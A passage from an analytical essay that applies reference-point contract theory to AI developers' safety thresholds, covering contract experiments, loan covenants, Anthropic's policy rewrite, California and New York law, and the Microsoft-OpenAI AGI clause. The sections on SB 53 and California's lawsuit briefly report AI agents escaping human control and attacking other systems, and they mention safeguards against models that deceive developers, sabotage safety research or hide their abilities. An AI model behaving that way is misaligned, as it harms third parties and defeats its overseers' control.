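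Only about half of the buyers with a range sent a message, and many of those who did promised more than they needed to. Some kept the promise and earned less, while others broke it and their sellers shaded much more often. Buyers who sent no message saw little shading (11 percent in low-cost rounds), possibly because sellers took their silence as a sign that they would not pay much. A developer's statement about how it plans to use its discretion is similar to such a message. If people respond to it in the same way, making an ambitious promise and later breaking it could leave the developer worse off than saying nothing. This is roughly Anthropic's reason for preferring goals it can achieve.

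*Let's Talk* (Brandts, Charness and Ellman, 2012) compared rigid and flexible contracts with and without free-form messages between buyer and seller. Each buyer dealt with one seller, with no competition between sellers. After both had learned the seller's cost, a buyer with a flexible contract could add a payment to the agreed price, and the seller then chose superior, neutral or inferior quality. Without communication, buyers earned 22 percent more from rigid contracts than from flexible ones. When the two could exchange messages, flexible contracts earned buyers 34 percent more than rigid ones and sellers 26 percent more. Buyers who could chat chose flexible contracts three times as often as rigid ones, and total earnings more than doubled.

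The experimenters also coded what people wrote. Under flexible contracts, pairs tended to do well if they had made clear what the buyer would pay at each cost. Under both kinds of contract, pairs tended to do well if their messages were friendly. For publication in 2016, Brandts and colleagues added a version that limited communication to stating the planned payments. This also favored flexible contracts, but much less than open conversation did.

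These results weaken the case for rigid terms, because a rigid contract may be useful mainly to people who can't talk, but they don't show that agreements have no influence. Brandts and colleagues explain their findings by a norm that people are responsible for their decisions and so should not feel entitled to more than they could foresee when they agreed. On this account, an informal understanding can serve as a reference point just as a signed contract can, even without a market. That extends Hart and Moore's idea to some of the looser arrangements in AI. But the traders knew the possible costs and could agree on a payment for each, which a developer and its customer cannot do for a capability that neither has imagined. Two people can also compare their expectations much more easily than a company and everyone who reads its published policy.

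### Requests to change a deal

A 2011 experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz tested option contracts, which let one party decide later whether to trade at a set price. In standard theory, some of these contracts are useless if the parties can renegotiate, because the party with the option can decline to use it and demand a better price. The contracts still helped in the laboratory. As Fehr and colleagues interpret the result, buyers often did not try to push the price down because they expected sellers to feel entitled to the agreed price and refuse anything less, even if the sellers lost money by refusing.

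Rajkamal Iyer and Antoinette Schoar found similar behavior among real traders. They sent people to order custom-made pens from wholesalers in India and then demand a lower price. Many wholesalers refused, even though it lost them a valuable sale. Krupka, Leider and Jiang (2021), in *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*, describe a companion experiment in which tailors were asked for a rush order. Both the tailors and the pen sellers often declined to renegotiate when the new terms seemed inappropriate to them.

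The field experiments are valuable because the participants were experienced traders with their own money at stake, who might have been expected to be less sensitive than students. They are also harder to interpret, because a wholesaler who gives in once may attract more such demands, and so may refuse to deter them as well as out of resentment. The random, anonymous matching in the laboratory largely rules out deterrence as a motive.

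Krupka and colleagues tested what happens to a promise when the person who made it asks for relief. Player A decided whether to trust player B, and at the same time B could promise to roll a die on A's behalf. If B rolled, A had a five-in-six chance of winning $10, and B received $4, $7 or $10 depending on chance. If B did not roll, B kept $10 and A got nothing. Keeping a promise to roll could cost B up to $6. A decided without seeing the promise, so it couldn't influence that decision. If A won nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had broken the promise or had rolled and been unlucky.

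More than 80 percent of participants promised anyway, and more than 40 percent of those who had promised rolled even when it cost them the most. In one version, a B who had drawn a low payoff then got an unexpected chance to ask A to bear half of the extra cost. Asking carried no penalty, but only about half asked. Those whose request A accepted were nearly 35 percent more likely to keep their promise than they would otherwise have been, perhaps partly because keeping it now cost them less. But when Krupka and colleagues asked participants what most people would consider appropriate, participants saw a stronger duty to roll after an accepted request than after a rejected one.

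For thresholds, this suggests that a developer may feel more bound by a shorter delay if it asked a partner for the change and got it than if it rewrote its own rule. The experiment does not test unilateral revision, so this is only a plausible extension.

Overly high expectations can also lead people to break a written term. Fischer and Grosch had students in Ghana act as sellers. Each promised a buyer a quantity of goods based on their expected output, and the buyer invested in the production. Sellers could then break the promise and sell to a better-paying market. Those who had overestimated their output did so more often, apparently to make up for earnings they had expected. To test whether overconfidence was a cause, the experimenters used an irrelevant number to raise some sellers' estimates, and found that higher expectations led to more broken promises.

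Breaches were also more common, though no larger, when random shocks could affect production. Fischer and Grosch think this is because people can blame a shock for a shortfall that was partly their own fault. Similarly, after a capability surprise, a developer that had expected its safeguards to be ready in time may see the delay as a loss and blame the surprise, even if its own planning was also too optimistic.

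### Numerical triggers in corporate loans

Companies that borrow from banks routinely agree to financial covenants, which are very similar to evaluation thresholds. A covenant of this kind is a condition that the borrower must keep meeting, often expressed as a number. For example, a firm might promise to keep its short-term assets above 1.5 times its short-term debts. If the ratio falls to 1.4, the firm has violated the covenant even if it has made every payment on time, and the lender may demand early repayment. Lenders usually use this right as leverage to obtain new terms instead of demanding repayment.

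In a 2009 paper, Michael Roberts and Amir Sufi studied loans from banks and other financial institutions to publicly traded American companies and found that the parties renegotiated more than 90 percent of the long-term agreements before the loans were due. The changes to the amount, interest and length of the loans were often large, and few resulted from financial distress. More often, the parties had learned something new about the borrower, or credit market conditions had changed.

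The original numbers in a contract can matter even if they are often revised. In 2008 Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts compared firms that had barely violated a loan covenant with firms that had barely complied. Such firms should be similar in most other ways, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the violation. Capital investment fell by about 13 percent after a violation. The drop was concentrated among firms whose lenders had more reason to worry about the managers' incentives or knew less about the business.

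This is strong evidence that a written number can change what a company does, even in a contract that the parties will probably revise. But it is not evidence that anyone treats the number as a standard of fairness. A violation gives the lender a new right to demand repayment. That changes the threat point, so a borrower who needs the money will make concessions whether or not anyone feels wronged, as the older theory of incomplete contracts predicts.

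Testing for a reference-point effect requires firms with the same rights today but different terms in the past. Suppose two borrowers must each keep a ratio of at least 1.2 and both stand at 1.3, but one originally promised 1.5. The lender has no right to demand anything from either. If it treats that borrower more harshly, the old promise may still be serving as a reference point. But the lender may also have demanded 1.5 because it knew the borrower was riskier, and that risk could explain the harsher treatment. Bartling and Schmidt avoided such problems by assigning identical fallbacks to the two groups, which nobody can do with real loans.

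Loan covenants also depend on a lender that gains the power to act when the borrower breaches them, just when the borrower would prefer to carry on as before. A threshold in a contract between an AI developer and a partner can work the same way. But when a developer crosses a threshold in its own safety framework, usually nobody else gains the right to stop it, so the covenant evidence gives little reason to expect similar results there.

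### Events that nobody had listed

In all the contract experiments with known figures, the surprises were mild. Fehr and colleagues told participants that the cost would be 20 or 80 and gave them the odds. Bartling and Schmidt's traders knew the chance that each weekday would be the right one. Participants also had time to get used to each outcome, because they played many rounds, fifteen in the 2011 experiment and twenty-four in Bartling and Schmidt's. Krupka and colleagues came closest to a real surprise by keeping the option to renegotiate secret, but their participants knew from the start that a promise might cost them $6.

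These experiments most resemble the case where an AI capability arrives earlier than planned, because the parties have at least named that event and agreed on what should follow. They are less like a case of ambiguous test results, because the buyers and sellers both saw the true cost on their screens and never had to argue about whether it had gone up. None of these experiments deals with a danger that no threshold covers, since the instructions listed every possible event.

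A laboratory experiment could get closer to that case by adding a cost in the final round that the instructions had never mentioned, with the buyer again free to replace the price. Suppose the new cost is 50 and the fixed price is 38. The old price left the seller 18 points above the usual cost of 20, and the same margin over the new cost would give a price of 68. If sellers accepted 68 calmly but shaded at 60, the old contract would still be shaping their sense of what was fair, even for a cost it had never covered. If they reacted to each price just as sellers without a contract did, the contract's influence would not have extended to events it didn't list.

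## Who can feel wronged when a threshold is changed, and what they can do

In Fehr, Hart and Zehnder's experiments, a seller who felt cheated could easily retaliate by choosing low quality. A developer that publishes a safety framework has readers rather than a trading partner of this kind, and some of them work for it, resell its models, test them or write the laws that govern it. Hart and Moore's mechanism can protect a threshold only if some of these readers feel entitled to the old terms and can withhold cooperation that the developer needs but can't enforce.

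### Staff, partners and testers

Employees fit the reference-point model best. They chose their employer in a competitive labor market, and a company's promise to hold back dangerous AI systems may attract people who would otherwise work elsewhere. The promise isn't in their employment contracts, but they may regard it as part of the deal.

Employees can also withhold a lot of effort. According to Karnofsky, protecting Anthropic's models against jailbreaks meant building filters into the production systems, keeping the filters cheap to run, and dealing with customers who complained about them. An engineer can complete every assigned task and still not look for a weakness that nobody has asked about. Karnofsky now thinks that when companies act in the spirit of their policies, they do so because they have "truly bought-in employees". This is close to Hart and Moore's distinction between the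 letter and the spirit of a contract.

Hart and Moore assume, however, that the aggrieved party loses nothing by shading. A safety engineer can lose a great deal, since a weaker filter endangers the people the threshold was supposed to protect. Those who care most about a threshold may therefore be the least willing to retaliate in their daily work. A colleague who cares mainly about the company's share price may have no grievance, because an earlier release could raise it.

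Staff can also resign or complain outside the company, though the law protects only some of those who speak out. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its protections.

It is less clear that commercial partners would feel wronged by a relaxed threshold. Platforms that resell Anthropic's models have to run the same filters and apply the same basic rules, so they could respond by installing updates slowly or passing on fewer reports of misuse. But many customers would prefer looser rules and would welcome the change. Karnofsky mentions false alarms that cause trouble for customers, and requests for exemptions that staff have to settle. These customers are more likely to feel wronged when the developer tightens a threshold, especially if they have built a product on answers that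 the model no longer gives.

Outside evaluators put effort into making thresholds work. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that hosts an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, guessed that about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding had gone into evaluations and the commitments based on them. Others in the discussion thought this too high, and a METR employee replied that only two or three of its staff had previously worked full time on technical AI safety. Testers who put in this effort could reasonably expect developers to act on their results. If developers did not, testers could withhold their time, their expertise and the credibility that an independent verdict gives a company.

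Evaluators face the same difficulty as the safety engineer, because if they refuse to test a model, the public knows less about it. They would also find it hard to keep their reputation for impartiality if they visibly punished a company for breaking a promise. The METR employee described the group's approach as "boring and neutral and straightforward".

### Governments and the public

Developers have offered governments something close to a bargain. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI (2025) urged California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. If the state had agreed, it would have relied on commitments made elsewhere instead of enforcing its own rules. No court can order a legislature to leave an industry alone, so a government can withdraw this form of cooperation.

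California used little of this power at first. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, a year after its letter, asked the state to strengthen the law it had earlier opposed. The breach at Hugging Face had made light regulation harder to defend, and a company in that position may prefer to help write the stricter rules.

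The public received the broadest promise but has the least to withhold if it is changed. Williams and Freund recall that Anthropic used to call its policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which anyone could take as addressed to them. But a person who has never used Claude has no business to withdraw, and losing one subscriber would hardly affect Anthropic. A customer who leaves also bears all the inconvenience, while any benefit from disciplining the company is shared by everyone. In the laboratory experiments, by contrast, each seller punished only the buyer who had treated him badly.

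### No price, no signature and no rival bids

A published threshold lacks three features of the contracts Hart and Moore had in mind, and each missing feature weakens the analogy differently.

Nobody pays for the threshold. In the earlier example, Alder could pay its large customer 19 million dollars to accept a shorter delay, but it has no way to pay the public. There is also no natural measure of how much each reader has lost. An employee who turned down a better-paid job because of the promise gave up something definite, but a reader who only found it reassuring did not.

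Only the developer signs the framework, so there is no signed agreement to settle who the parties are and which text counts. People may rely on a blog post, a recruiter's remark or a footnote, and form different ideas of what the company promised. By contrast, Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, describes a binding agreement that Bonta signed when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. It requires, among other things, an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. Because the agreement is binding, OpenAI presumably can't drop that requirement as easily as it can amend its Preparedness Framework.

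Developers also don't bid against each other for the public's acceptance of their thresholds, so no competitive market establishes what a fair threshold would be. When experimenters imposed prices that nobody had bid for or agreed to, sellers shaded considerably even under fixed prices. By analogy, some readers may resent a threshold from the start because they think it too weak, and they would not cooperate fully even if the developer never changed it.

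### What Anthropic's critics thought it had promised

The response to version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows that some people felt entitled to the old terms. Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. He had been asking them about a different promise, not to push AI capabilities forward, which he believed Anthropic had made and broken. The employees disputed that the company had broken any such promise. In almost every conversation, he says, they contrasted this supposed promise with the policy, which they called an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to.

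Karnofsky replied that his writing on such commitments had generally discussed escape clauses, and had presented the commitments as a route to regulation, not to a voluntary pause. Another participant quoted an earlier report in which Karnofsky had written that developers would delay a model "if needed", with no exception for competition. But the same report later proposed that a company might stop honoring its commitments if a less careful developer was close to overtaking it. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent. He objected that other Anthropic employees had never told him the policy depended on what rivals did. At most, they had said that Anthropic would revise it as it learned what worked.

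Habryka's account, written during an argument, recalls private conversations with people he doesn't name. But Williams and Freund, who are more sympathetic to the new policy, describe a similar impression. They point out that the escape clause made all the old commitments conditional in principle. They also say that many people seem to have understood the promise to pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

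Habryka's sense of entitlement seems to have come mainly from conversation rather than the text. In the laboratory, buyers' nonbinding messages about price had a similar effect on sellers. A developer may therefore create reference points through what its employees tell people, and a footnote may do little to lower the expectations they have raised.

Habryka also called a revision based on experience "drastically different" from one that made the commitment depend on other companies. The sellers in the laboratory made a similar distinction when they accepted a new price after costs had risen but punished a buyer who had simply cut the price.

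Prior expectations seem to have mattered too. One commenter had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments and was sadder about Karnofsky's attitude to regulation. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that the company would pause, reacted negatively at first but viewed the update more favorably as they studied it. This fits the rival assumption that people feel entitled to what they realistically expect, although the reactions of a few people who chose to write about the policy can't settle the question.

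### Complaints and lost cooperation

A complaint becomes shading only when somebody withholds something that the developer needs. Version 3.0 drew many complaints, but there is little evidence of shading. Williams and Freund report a loss of trust, but they don't report that anyone resigned, cancelled a contract or stopped working with Anthropic as an evaluator. Even if some employees made career decisions based on the old promise, that doesn't show that any of them now work less hard.

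METR's conduct even suggests that it did not shade. Its November review of Anthropic's Risk Report drew on private material from the company, so the two were clearly still cooperating. METR's criticism of the company's conclusions isn't shading, because an evaluator's job is to give an honest verdict.

Anthropic may also have lost influence over other companies. Version 3.0 relies on persuading the whole industry to adopt recommendations that Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone, which one commenter compared to preaching veganism while eating meat. Other companies may take Anthropic's advice less seriously for that reason. Williams and Freund fear that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But a rival that does so is not retaliating against a broken promise, and probably welcomes the excuse.

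Researchers could look for shading more directly by checking whether staff took longer to fix weaknesses in the filters after February 2026, whether more safety researchers turned down job offers, or whether outside experts gave the company fewer hours. They would need to compare the company with a similar developer that had kept its policy, because hiring and workloads change for many other reasons. Much of this data is inside the companies, which may be one reason complaints are much easier to find than evidence of shading.

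### When a change is worth the resentment

A hypothetical example shows how much the reason for a change could matter. Suppose Alder depends on $40 million worth of cooperation that it can't enforce, and would gain $15 million by dropping its virology rule. The table uses the laboratory shading rates for cases where the buyer kept a fixed price, replaced it because costs had risen, or cut it opportunistically. The other figures are in millions of dollars.

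| | Shading rate | Expected loss | Extra loss from the change | Gain of 15 minus extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule kept | 6% | 2.4 | – | – |
| Justified change | 15% | 6.0 | 3.6 | 11.4 |
| Opportunistic change | 52% | 20.8 | 18.4 | −3.4 |

Alder should make the change if people see it as justified and keep the rule if they see it as opportunistic. More generally, if V is the value of the cooperation at stake, s the shading rate after the change and G the gain, the change pays if

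G > (s − 0.06)V.

V depends on who feels wronged. If half of the cooperation comes from customers who would welcome a looser rule, only 20 million is at stake. Even an opportunistic change then costs Alder just 9.2 million in lost cooperation, which leaves it 5.8 million ahead. If the model is worth 200 million to Alder, resentment can't protect the rule at any rate of shading, because the company has only 40 million in cooperation to lose.

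These laboratory rates do not transfer to AI companies. They come from students who each dealt with one buyer and had one cheap way to hurt him. Nobody has measured these rates for engineers or evaluators, and they could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's critics and defenders also disagree about whether competition justified the new policy, so the change may look necessary to one employee and opportunistic to another.

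### What the law adds

When legal duties back a threshold, an enforcer can act without having a grievance or a business relationship with the developer. Williams and Freund note that voluntary frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The table lists the main duties. The New York law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

| | Following the framework | Changing the framework | Penalties |
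|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Up to $1 million per violation, in a suit that only the attorney general can bring |
| New York's RAISE Act | A large developer must have a framework and follow it | Publish material changes | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
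| EU Code of Practice | A signatory may proceed only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable | Record how and why the text changed, and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. One commenter on Anthropic's rewrite cited the Code to dispute Karnofsky's view that no government had come close to requiring a pause under certain circumstances. The Code requires a signatory to stop if it finds the risks unacceptable. But the signatory writes the criteria in its own framework and judges whether its model meets them, so the Code is weaker than an outside limit would be.

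All three regimes let a developer change its thresholds. They mainly prevent it from ignoring the current text or changing it in secret. This resembles Hart and Moore's strict view of renegotiation, under which a party needs an objective reason to depart from the original terms. However, SB 53 doesn't require the developer's justification to be a good one, and the 30-day limit means it may appear after the developer has released the model.

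The law may also discourage ambitious promises. If a company can be penalized for breaking its framework but not for writing a modest one, its lawyers have good reason to recommend modest wording. The same commenter observed that Anthropic was the first company to rewrite its policy so that it no longer committed the company to a binding limit. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so SB 53 probably wasn't the main reason for the rewrite. But the incentive to promise less applies to that document too.

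### An alleged breach of OpenAI's framework

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect in January 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

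OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". In the model's safety report, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that this model lacked such autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

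Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not think the text was ambiguous. He thought OpenAI was blaming the wording to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The law has a gap here, because a developer that amends its threshold must publish a justification, but one that reinterprets the old text can claim it has changed nothing. When the wording is ambiguous, the developer and the watchdog can each feel entitled to their preferred reading and believe the other is acting in bad faith.

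Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it as needed. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### California's suit against OpenAI

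In *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, lawyers at Jenner & Block anticipated enforcement by the attorney general. He did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over the cyberattack on Hugging Face in July. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. However, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

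The suit relies partly on OpenAI's written promises. The opening paragraphs of the complaint allege that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict control. Those paragraphs do not name the Preparedness Framework or allege that OpenAI crossed one of its thresholds. Still, the legal theory could apply to a threshold. If a company tells the public that it follows a policy and then doesn't, the attorney general can argue that the statement was deceptive, even without a signed contract. Because the theory depends on a false statement, it is less useful against a company that openly changes its policy before departing from it.

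The remedies could also change Alder's calculation. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which matters to a large developer only if the court finds very many violations. But Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. If a court took back the 15 million that Alder had gained by breaking its rule, Alder would not profit from the breach even if everyone continued to cooperate.

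The suit also shows how much the public depends on someone with the power to investigate. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint. People can't resent a breach they never hear about. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", so their warnings have at least reached an official who can act on them.

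OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. In his first point, he compares OpenAI with its rivals, while the attorney general compares it with what it told the public. Hart and Moore's model supports the attorney general's standard unless rivals' practice has moved far from the original terms.

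Members of the public have also sued. Four days before the attorney general did, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. They want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their demand goes well beyond any threshold these companies have published. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with AI agents that escaped human control and attacked other organizations' systems, so the plaintiffs would have had much the same grievance even if no developer had written a safety framework.

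## The artificial general intelligence clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Unlike the readers of a safety framework, Microsoft and OpenAI had negotiated and signed a contract, and each could withhold things the other needed. Several of the contract's terms depended on a capability threshold, artificial general intelligence (AGI). No other known AI agreement is as close to the one between the buyer and seller in Hart and Moore's model.

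### What the clause did

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in return for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial license to its technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A page on the company's website, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*, excluded AGI from Microsoft's licenses and left OpenAI's nonprofit board to determine when AGI had arrived.

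After an AGI declaration, Microsoft could keep using existing models but risked losing access to later ones, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025). The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. Fortune (2025) reported a broader restriction, under which Microsoft could not pursue its own AGI research at all or train models above a certain size. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in 2024 to lead its consumer AI unit, called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale.

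None of the reported terms required OpenAI to test a model or delay its release. Crossing the threshold would have changed who could sell the technology and who received the revenue. The clause protected the public only in that it kept AGI out of a commercial partner's hands and under a nonprofit board's control.

The incentives were also the reverse of those in a safety framework. OpenAI would have gained by declaring AGI, because it could then have kept its most valuable models to itself. A report in Fortune (2025) said OpenAI could possibly use its power to declare AGI to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would use this power too early.

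### A threshold measured in profit

The charter's definition leaves much open to dispute, such as which work counts as economically valuable. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the two firms had agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. According to the summary that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

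OpenAI's for-profit arm capped what investors could earn, but the cap was high. In a 2019 email that the technology news site GeekWire found among court documents, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, doubted that it was "terribly constraining". Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion. That figure isn't directly comparable with the $100 billion threshold, which also covered other early investors. But the two are close enough to suggest that the threshold worked more as a payback condition than as a test of machine intelligence, since Microsoft would lose its rights at roughly the point where it could expect to have earned its target return.

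Even this definition left room for dispute, because it referred to the ability to generate profits, which somebody would have to forecast. The published accounts also differ on how the definition worked. In Ticong's version, the profit level was an alternative to a declaration by the board, so either could end Microsoft's access. That would better explain Microsoft's worry about an early declaration. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion, so profits of $100 billion were still far off.

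The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which companies use to pass the risk of hurricanes or pandemics to investors. Early bonds had opaque terms, and after a 2008 hurricane one reinsurer spent five years in a legal fight with bondholders over what the bonds covered. Later bonds moved toward triggers that anyone can observe. The profit definition also made the clause's trigger clearer, but it did so by measuring profit instead of capability.

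### From a board to a panel to a date

Microsoft and OpenAI announced a nonbinding memorandum on the next phase of their partnership in a joint statement on September 11, 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). The binding agreement of October 28 weakened the clause in two ways. OpenAI could no longer trigger it alone, because an expert panel had to confirm any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner, with "appropriate safety guardrails" that the companies did not specify in the announcement.

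Other terms still depended on AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research (the confidential methods used to develop models) would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay within limits on computing power, which OpenAI described as far above what leading models then required.

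The panel served only as a check on OpenAI, since nothing in the announced terms let Microsoft start the process, and Microsoft had little reason to want to. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that nobody outside knew how the panel would work or what definition it would use. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the firms had not named the panel's members or criteria. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term", according to another Decoder article. The new agreement reduced the risk of an opportunistic declaration but gave outsiders no clearer idea of what would count as AGI.

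The old definition set the threshold at the maximum profit owed to investors, so it may have stopped making sense after the restructuring. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified about the restructuring in Elon Musk's lawsuit against both firms. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), the restructuring removed the cap on Microsoft's returns, which left no maximum to use as a threshold. OpenAI's *Our structure* confirms that all shareholders now own conventional stock. The firms could have kept $100 billion as a fixed figure or replaced the definition, but they have not published a new one.

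On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the October terms still applied. Microsoft's license remained exclusive, and the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. On April 27, the firms amended the agreement. The table compares the announced terms.

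| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, with a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to research | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
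| Expert panel | Verifies a declaration by OpenAI | Not mentioned |
| Limits on computing power | Apply before AGI if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop it | Not mentioned |

Willison concluded that the clause was dead, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They are right about the terms worth the most money. The license is no longer exclusive, so the arrival of AGI can't end its exclusivity, and the revenue share now runs until a set date. But the firms called the change an amendment, and their announcement does not mention the research rights. If the amendment left those rights unchanged, a verified declaration of AGI could still end them before 2030.

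Hart and Moore's model gives a reason to prefer a fixed end date for the payments, because a revenue share, like a price, only divides the gains. Under the October terms, the payments might have stopped in 2028 or continued for decades, depending on how a panel interpreted "artificial general intelligence", a term that neither chief executive found useful. Either firm could have done better or worse under the April terms than under the October terms, but both gained a schedule that no future model could change. OpenAI cited "greater predictability" among the benefits.

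### What was left of the old threshold

Judged by its wording, the clause survived October 2025 in a weaker form but mostly did not survive April 2026. OpenAI's public description of its structure also no longer includes the board's power to determine when AGI has arrived.

The test of action has no clear result, because no declaration took effect while the main terms were in force. In February 2026 Microsoft still had the exclusive rights that AGI would have ended, but it agreed to give them up in April. One of the threshold's consequences therefore happened without the trigger, which is a reason not to judge a threshold by whether its consequence eventually came about.

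There is some evidence that the earlier terms influenced the April agreement. It kept October's end date for the license and the old percentage for the revenue share, and its 2030 limit on the revenue share matches the earlier limit on research rights. The announcement also promises that the payments will not depend on OpenAI's technological progress, which would seem odd to readers who did not remember that they once did. This is what one would expect if each contract serves as the reference point for the next. But the terms could also have carried over because lawyers reuse dates and percentages to save work, or because both firms would have fallen back on the October terms if the April talks had failed.

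### Bargaining power or a sense of entitlement?

The threat-point theory explains the October agreement without appealing to resentment. Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI needed approval for major decisions from investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that this requirement covered the conversion of OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. According to GeekWire, a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of 2025. Microsoft could therefore block funding that OpenAI badly wanted, while OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI and end Microsoft's access to future models.

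Each firm gave up some of its power over the other. Microsoft approved the conversion and lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. In return it received rights to models built after AGI, a stake worth about $135 billion, and a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of cloud services. Commercial interest alone might explain these terms.

A sense of entitlement could also have produced the October terms. Under the old contract, OpenAI could feel entitled to keep everything it built after AGI, and Microsoft could feel entitled to exclusive use of everything until its investment had paid off. The October terms lie between these positions. Microsoft got the later models, but only through 2032, and its research rights could end sooner. In his testimony, Nadella gave a moral justification for Microsoft's stake in the for-profit company. He acknowledged that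 it was now larger than the nonprofit's, but attributed this to the risk Microsoft had taken. Hart and Moore would expect a party to a joint venture to think this way about its own contribution. But Nadella was defending his company before a jury, and he was talking about shares, not AGI.

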